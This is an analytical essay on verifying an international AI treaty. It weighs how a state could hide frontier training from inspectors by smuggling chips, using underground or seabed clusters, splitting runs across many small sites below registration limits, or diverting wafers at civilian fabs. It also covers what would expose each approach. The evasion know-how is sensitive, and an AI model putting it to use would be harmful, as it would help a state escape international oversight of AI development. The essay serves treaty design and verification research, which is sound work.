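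Customs records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is fewer than 500 chips at around $30,000 each. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips named in them.

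A treaty would add inspectors at factories and data centers, so fewer chips should disappear. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the US and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and openly, a proposal called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports the group's optimistic estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would find most in giant data centers and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

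The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000 chips. If each were about as fast as an H100, they would draw around 430 MW and could finish the 10^27 run in 11 weeks. This is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is for a single site, while Plan A's 1.5 percent covers all of a country's hidden chips. A state would have to divide the 430 MW among several sites to keep each one below 100 MW.

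The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under Plan A, declared projects would keep advancing with about 65 times as much computing as the secret one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt frontier training, so the same hidden chips would be more dangerous because no larger project would be competing with them.

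Plan A also assumes that the supply of new chips is easy to control, since only a few factories can make them. The 1.5 percent covers only chips that exist when the agreement begins, so any that a state later made on older production lines would add to that figure.

### Disguised, underground and underwater sites

Teague and colleagues consider ordinary industrial buildings the easiest disguise. Equipment arrives in normal shipments, workers coming and going attract no attention, and there is little unusual construction to photograph. The power connection, cooling equipment, heat and staff could still reveal the site. An inspector who got inside would recognize the racks at once, so the disguise works only as long as nobody has a reason to visit.

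Housing the cluster in a mine or an artificial cavern would hide the building from satellites while still letting technicians reach the machines. But the heat has to come to the surface. If air carries it out, the 17 MW site's flow of about 1,070 cubic meters a second would need a shaft nearly 12 meters across, even with the air moving at 10 meters a second. A water-cooled site would release a steady warm stream. Digging also leaves traces, though Teague and colleagues note that a state could pass the work off as mining or civil engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten think vibration sensors would be especially useful for detecting underground sites, if inspectors could place them close enough.

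Companies have run small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers at a depth of 36 meters off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Together they drew 240 kW, and less than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. In China, Highlander operates two capsules off the island of Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling would not be a problem, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts and the sea absorbs the heat. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule.

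Older chips would make this worse, because a run needs more of them. If each chip caused interruptions at the rate Meta saw, the 10^25 run, with 47,000 V100s, would be interrupted about 22 times a day, and the 10^27 run, with 4.7 million, would be interrupted every 40 seconds.

Satellites would be unlikely to find an underwater cluster once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of 0.17 meters a second would limit warming of the water above a 200 MW cluster to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. By the same method, the 17 MW site would need a current of about 0.03 meters a second if it were 45 meters across. The heat of a large cluster would be easier to detect in calm water. A 150 MW cluster in a lake could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

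Sound would be a slightly better clue. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and an underwater microphone could probably detect the hum from 5 to 20 km away. A microphone that close would usually be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need a sonar image of the seabed to identify the source.

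Construction would be much more visible than operation. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Analysts can follow these ships by their radio transponders and use radar satellites to find any that switch them off. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so few shipyards could make the capsules. These clues would be weaker for the 17 MW site, which would need only about nine 2 MW capsules and a much smaller cable.

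### Splitting a run across many sites

A state could also use distributed training, which divides a training run among many small sites connected by the internet. Each site would process part of the training data on a few chips and periodically exchange results with the others. Total electricity use would not fall, but each site's heat and power draw would be small enough to be hard for satellites and utilities to detect.

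The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a registration limit of 16 H100s per cluster. It counts chips as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The draft therefore already banned unregistered distributed runs above the limit, but inspectors who found a single small site could hardly prove that it belonged to one. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft, describes this as a loophole and adds a memory limit. Any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register.

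Limiting memory is useful because common training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, an adjustable number in the model. A site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters on its own. A larger model has to be split among several sites, which then have to exchange data much more often. MIRI calculates that the new rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments to a scale nobody has tried, so they could be too high or too low.

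The memory limit especially restricts older chips, which tend to have more memory relative to their speed. Forty V100s with 32 gigabytes each reach the limit with a third of the computing power of 16 H100s. The table shows how many sites a 100-day run would need if each site stayed within both limits and splitting the run did not slow it down.

| | H100s at 50% utilization | V100s at GPT-3's utilization |
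|---|---|---|
| Most chips per site | 16 | 40 |
| Power per site | 23 kW | 14 kW |
| Sites for 10^24 FLOP | 14 | 120 |
| Sites for 10^25 FLOP | 140 | 1,200 |
| Sites for 10^27 FLOP | 14,000 | 120,000 |

V100s need about eight times as many sites as H100s. Better software could cut that to about three times, because the chips that trained GPT-3 ran at low utilization.

Splitting the run between sites slows training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a full set of updates in 16-bit numbers takes up 350 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes almost two minutes, while each of GPT-3's training steps took about 14 seconds. If the sites exchanged everything after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Developers can exchange updates less often or compress them, but the model then usually learns less from the same amount of computing.

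Spreading the machines across many sites also takes many more people. Somebody has to find each building, install the machines and return when they break. The 10^25 run on V100s would have 22 interruptions a day. If a tenth of interruptions needed a visit, technicians would make about two trips a day for that run and more than 200 a day for the 10^27 run. Each site also adds to the risk of exposure. If every site had a 0.1 percent chance of being found during the run, inspectors would have a 13 percent chance of finding at least one of 140 sites and a 70 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,200.

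Finding one site would not necessarily expose the others, because the operator could disguise the traffic between them. MIRI still considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep such a network secret. A frontier training run would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the network in return for a reward and protection. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site and look for evidence of links to the others.

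Scher and Thiergart are less confident. They expect a cheating state to choose highly distributed training, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. One of their preferred safeguards is to limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips, so that the group can run a finished model but can't join a larger training run. This limit would work only on chips inspectors already knew about.

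MIRI's confidence is well founded for the 10^27 run, which would need 120,000 secret sites full of V100s. It is less justified for the 10^24 run, which would need about 120 sites. Each would use as much electricity as 13 American homes, and a government could staff them with people it already trusts with military secrets.

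## Does avoiding chip-factory inspectors only move the evidence to the data center?

For the 10^27 run, avoiding factory inspectors only moves the evidence to the data center. The data center would draw about 100 times as much power as a factory that spent a year making its chips, and it would be hard to hide wherever the chips came from. For the 10^25 run, the evidence moves to a 17 MW site that a careful state might be able to disguise. For the 10^24 run, avoiding inspectors would remove most of the physical evidence, because a civilian factory could make all the chips with about three hours' worth of its output and the data center would need only two or three ordinary cooling units.

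### Chips and wafers for each run

At GPT-3's utilization, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 4.7 million V100s. The number of wafers follows from how many working chips each wafer supplies:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

A V100 measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and about 60 fit on a 12-inch wafer. If 60 percent of them work (a 60 percent yield), each wafer supplies about 36 usable chips.

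A yield of 60 percent is plausible but not guaranteed. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonClarity*, estimate yield with a standard formula:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

A 60 percent yield for the V100 corresponds to 0.06 defects per square centimeter, which would be a very clean process. At 0.1 defects the yield falls to 44 percent, and at 0.2 it falls to 20 percent. But NVIDIA put 84 processing blocks on the V100 and uses only 80, so it can still sell many chips that have a faulty block. An experienced plant could therefore reach 60 percent, while a new one might need two or three times as many wafers.

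| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100-size chips | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| Wafers | 130 | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Equivalent output of a plant making 30,000 wafers a month | 3 hours | 32 hours | 4.3 months |
| Electricity to make the wafers | 150 MWh | 1,500 MWh | 150,000 MWh |
| Electricity for the run | 4,100 MWh | 41,000 MWh | 4.1 million MWh |

The plant in the table is the size of the first phase of a 22nm and 28nm factory in Singapore, on which UMC planned to spend up to $5 billion. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so the wafers for the smallest run would fill just over five boxes.

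Older chips also increase the amount of manufacturing an evader has to hide. The largest run needs 230,000 H100s, or about 6,400 wafers at the same yield as V100s. It needs 20 times as many V100s, or 10 times as many if better software doubles their utilization, and the number of wafers grows by about the same factor because the two chips are almost exactly the same size. If 28nm chips of this size drew as much power as V100s, the 3.3 GW site would hold about 9 million of them, made from 250,000 wafers.

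### Electricity at the factory and at the data center

In published models of chipmaking, a 12-inch wafer takes about 640 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity at 28nm and 850 at 14nm. Figures for SMIC, China's largest foundry, suggest that actual use is higher. SMIC used 4,065 million kWh in 2024. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, SMIC's shipments grew 20.9 percent in 2025 to about 9.7 million wafers, counted at 8-inch size, so it shipped about 8.0 million in 2024. SMIC counts a 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers of 8-inch size in its *2025 Annual Report*, which gives an average of about 1,140 kWh per 12-inch wafer.

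That average covers all of the company's processes, including old ones with few steps, so a 14nm wafer probably takes more. SMIC also reports 12.08 kWh for each mask layer (one printed pattern) on an 8-inch wafer, or 27 kWh on a 12-inch one. At 60 layers, a rough figure for a 14nm process, a 12-inch wafer would take about 1,600 kWh.

Part of the gap between the models and the accounts may come from what the models include. imec, a Belgian research center for chip technology, estimated energy use in 2020 by multiplying each machine's average power by the time it spends on a wafer. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) attributes 40 to 50 percent of a fab's electricity to uses outside the process itself, such as building systems and utilities. An estimate that left these out would be too low by almost half.

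At 1,140 kWh per wafer, making one working chip takes about 32 kWh. A V100 in GPT-3's cluster drew 363 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so it would use 32 kWh in less than four days. Over a 100-day run, it would use about 870 kWh, 27 times as much as the factory used to make it.

Manufacturing the chips would use 2 to 5 percent as much electricity as the training run, depending on whether the lower or higher figure per wafer is used. A new plant would use more, since Chen and colleagues cite a 2.6-fold improvement in energy efficiency at 28nm during the first three years of mass production. Even if the 1,140 kWh figure is increased to account for this, manufacturing would use less than a tenth as much electricity as the run. These figures exclude the energy needed to make memory, packaging and servers.

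The difference in power is larger still, because a factory can spread its work over a longer period. A plant that made 130,000 wafers in a year would draw about 17 MW on average for that work, while the data center would draw 1.7 GW. The same plant would need about 3,200 cubic meters of water a day at SMIC's average water use, and a data center that relied on cooling towers would evaporate up to 60,000.

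For the smallest run, neither amount of electricity would stand out against a factory's normal consumption. Gallagher calculates that a small 28nm fab, making about a million wafers a year, could save around 6 million kWh a year by improving a tenth of its wet-cleaning steps. The entire 10^24 run would use 4.1 million kWh.

### A secret factory or an open one

A state could make the chips in a secret new factory or in part of a known civilian one. Inspectors would be much more likely to detect the secret factory than covert production at the civilian one.

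A secret factory can't shrink in proportion to its output. The smallest run needs 130 wafers, or fewer than three a week over a year, but the factory would still need at least one of every type of machine, a clean room with filtered air, very pure water and a supply of hazardous gases. Only a few companies make the lithography machines, and they know their customers.

The factory would also need many workers. SMIC had about 19,200 employees in 2024, or one for every 186 twelve-inch wafers a year. At that ratio, making 130,000 wafers a year would take about 700 people, any of whom might reveal the factory. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly, and suggest that international regulations with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect one.

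However, a state could build a new mature-node plant openly and call it civilian. *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips* (Lim, 2024) reports that Chinese manufacturers were due to start operations at 18 chip projects that year, almost certainly for mature chips, so one more would not look suspicious.

Hiding production in an existing plant is easier still. A state that controls a declared mature-node plant can run AI wafers on the declared machines and record them as car chips, test wafers or scrap. They would use the same silicon, chemicals and water as the plant's other wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests checking a fab's design information to find hidden rooms where secret machines could be kept, but a state using the declared machines wouldn't need hidden rooms.

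There is plenty of ordinary production to hide among. TechInsights' *Beyond the Leading Edge* projects that nodes larger than 26nm will make up nearly 40 percent of all silicon shipments through 2030. The state could also use spare capacity instead of taking wafers from paying customers. TrendForce reports that SMIC ran at 93.5 percent of its capacity in 2025. At that rate, a plant that could make 30,000 wafers a month would have spare capacity for about 2,000 a month. That would fill the order for the 10^25 run in about three weeks, but the order for the 10^27 run would take more than five years.

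For the largest run, the state would therefore have to use several plants or displace a lot of civilian production, and some customers would notice late deliveries. 130,000 wafers would be about 3 percent of SMIC's total output in 2025, but a much larger share of its 14nm output, because most of its wafers use older processes.

An inspector inside the plant could still catch a diversion. A wafer of V100-size chips looks different from a wafer of simple car chips, with about 60 large rectangles instead of thousands of small ones. The plant would also need a new set of masks, the plates that hold the chip's patterns. Scher and Thiergart propose inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews to look for unauthorized production or distribution, and rate physical inspection of chip plants as highly feasible within a year. Wasil and colleagues add continuous monitoring, which the START I nuclear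 treaty provided for at some facilities. These measures could work at mature-node plants too, but inspectors would have to cover many more sites and account for a few boxes of wafers among tens of thousands.

No case of a state diverting wafers in this way is publicly known. The closest known example is Huawei's purchase of AI processors from TSMC through another company. There the customer deceived the foundry, whereas a state could have its foundry's help.

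### Memory and packaging

The processor is only one part of an AI chip. In their case for production controls, Koopmanschap and Barten count high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, along with advanced logic chips and EUV machines. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to that memory, and no alternative matches its scale and yield.

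A state using 28nm to 14nm processors avoids the bottlenecks in advanced logic and EUV machines. It would still need memory and packaging if it copied the V100, which has four stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The 10^27 run would need nearly 19 million stacks. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that many missing stacks if they compared the three companies' production with the number of stacks in declared AI chips. The 10^24 run would need 19,000 stacks, which a state could set aside before the treaty began.

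Packaging is a weaker control for old chips than for new ones. NVIDIA was already selling the V100 in 2017, so an evader would only have to match 2017 packaging, at whatever yield it could tolerate. It could also avoid both bottlenecks by using ordinary graphics memory, as NVIDIA did with the 28nm M40. The processors would then wait longer for data, and the run would need more chips, more electricity or more time. So controls on memory would make the data center larger even if they didn't stop the project.

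### Which end is easier to find?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to remain easier to detect than the clusters they supply, even if the computing needed for a violation falls enough to make smaller, simpler factories feasible. They therefore expect that inspectors would lose track of hidden clusters before they lost track of the factories.

The claim that a secret chip factory is harder to hide than a data center comes without measurements, but the minimum size of a factory supports it for small runs. A state that built a secret factory for the 10^24 run would have to hide a complete production line to supply a cluster the size of a supermarket. For the 10^27 run, however, the cluster would draw 100 times as much power as the factory. If the chips come from an open civilian plant, the comparison doesn't apply because there is no secret factory to find.

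| Run on 12nm chips | Chips from a secret new factory | Chips diverted from an open factory |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | The factory is easier to find | Neither is likely to stand out |
| 10^25 FLOP | The factory is probably easier to find | The data center is the main evidence, unless the state disguises it well |
| 10^27 FLOP | Both stand out, and the data center draws far more power | The data center stands out, and the factories lose a noticeable share of their output |

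**10^27 FLOP.** A hidden site could plausibly draw at most about 100 MW, so the state would have to divide the 1.7 GW among 17 sites. If each had an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 did would be about 2 percent. Better software would halve the number of sites and raise the chance to around 15 percent. The argument that evasion only moves the evidence is therefore strong at this scale. The old chips are only part of the reason, since the same run on H100s would draw 330 MW and would also be hard to hide.

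The extra electricity matters most for the 10^25 FLOP training run, because it raises the site's power from 3.3 MW to 17 MW. Satellite searches would probably find a 17 MW site if the state did nothing to disguise it. If the state does disguise it, inspectors may have lost the factory evidence and gained little in return.

The state could also spread the training run over a full year, which would require about 13,000 chips, 360 wafers and 4.7 MW. The factory would supply fewer wafers and the data center would be smaller, but inspectors would have more than three times as long to find the site.

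The argument mostly fails at 10^24 FLOP. The diverted wafers would be 0.4 percent of one month's output at a single plant, and the cluster would draw 1.7 MW. A state might not even need a factory, because 4,700 used V100s would be enough.

Inspectors would then depend mainly on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out hidden data centers as a separate goal from checking declared ones. Three of its six layers of verification use features of AI chips or devices attached to them, which don't help at a site inspectors don't know about. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which could reveal a violation at either the factory or the data center. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

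Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Their study concerns thousands of high-end chips running for months, whereas this run would need the equivalent of about 230 H100s. A project that small would involve few people who could be recruited as informants.

### The order in which the evidence appears

Evidence from the factory appears before the chips exist, and a larger data center can't make up for losing that early warning. The table gives a rough order of stages for a project that starts from nothing, though some would overlap.

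| Stage | Approximate time needed | What inspectors might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Building a secret factory | Years | Construction, purchases of machines |
| Designing the chip and making masks | A year or more | Recruitment of engineers, mask orders |
| Processing each batch of wafers | Two to three months | Wafers with unusually large chips |
| Adding memory and packaging | Weeks to months | Missing memory, packaging orders |
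| Building or converting the data center | 4 to 20 months | Cooling units, a substation, a grid connection |
| Training | 100 days | Heat, steady electricity use, power swings |

A state that diverts wafers from an open plant skips the first stage, which would have given inspectors the longest warning. It could also spend years stockpiling the finished chips without thermal satellites or electricity meters detecting them, because chips in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat.

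Once training begins, inspectors have little time. Suppose they needed a month to notice a 100-day run and another month to get permission to enter the building. They would arrive with about 40 days of training left, and the state would already have a partly trained model. If they arrived after training ended, they could confiscate the chips but not every copy of the model. A model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors who found the diverted wafers at the factory could stop the project before it trained anything.

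Evidence also lasts longer at the data center than at the factory. A batch of wafers leaves the factory after two or three months, and inspectors who missed it would have to rely on masks, production records or employees' memories. A cluster stays in place for as long as the state wants to use it, probably for more than one training run, so inspectors would have more chances to find it.

The delay matters least for the largest site, because its construction would give warning. Workers would need many months to clear land, install hundreds of cooling units and connect the site to 1.7 GW of grid power before training could start at full scale. A 17 MW cluster could be installed in an existing building within a few months, and much of the work would look like an ordinary renovation. The first measurable sign of the 1.7 MW cluster might be the electricity it used on the first day of training.
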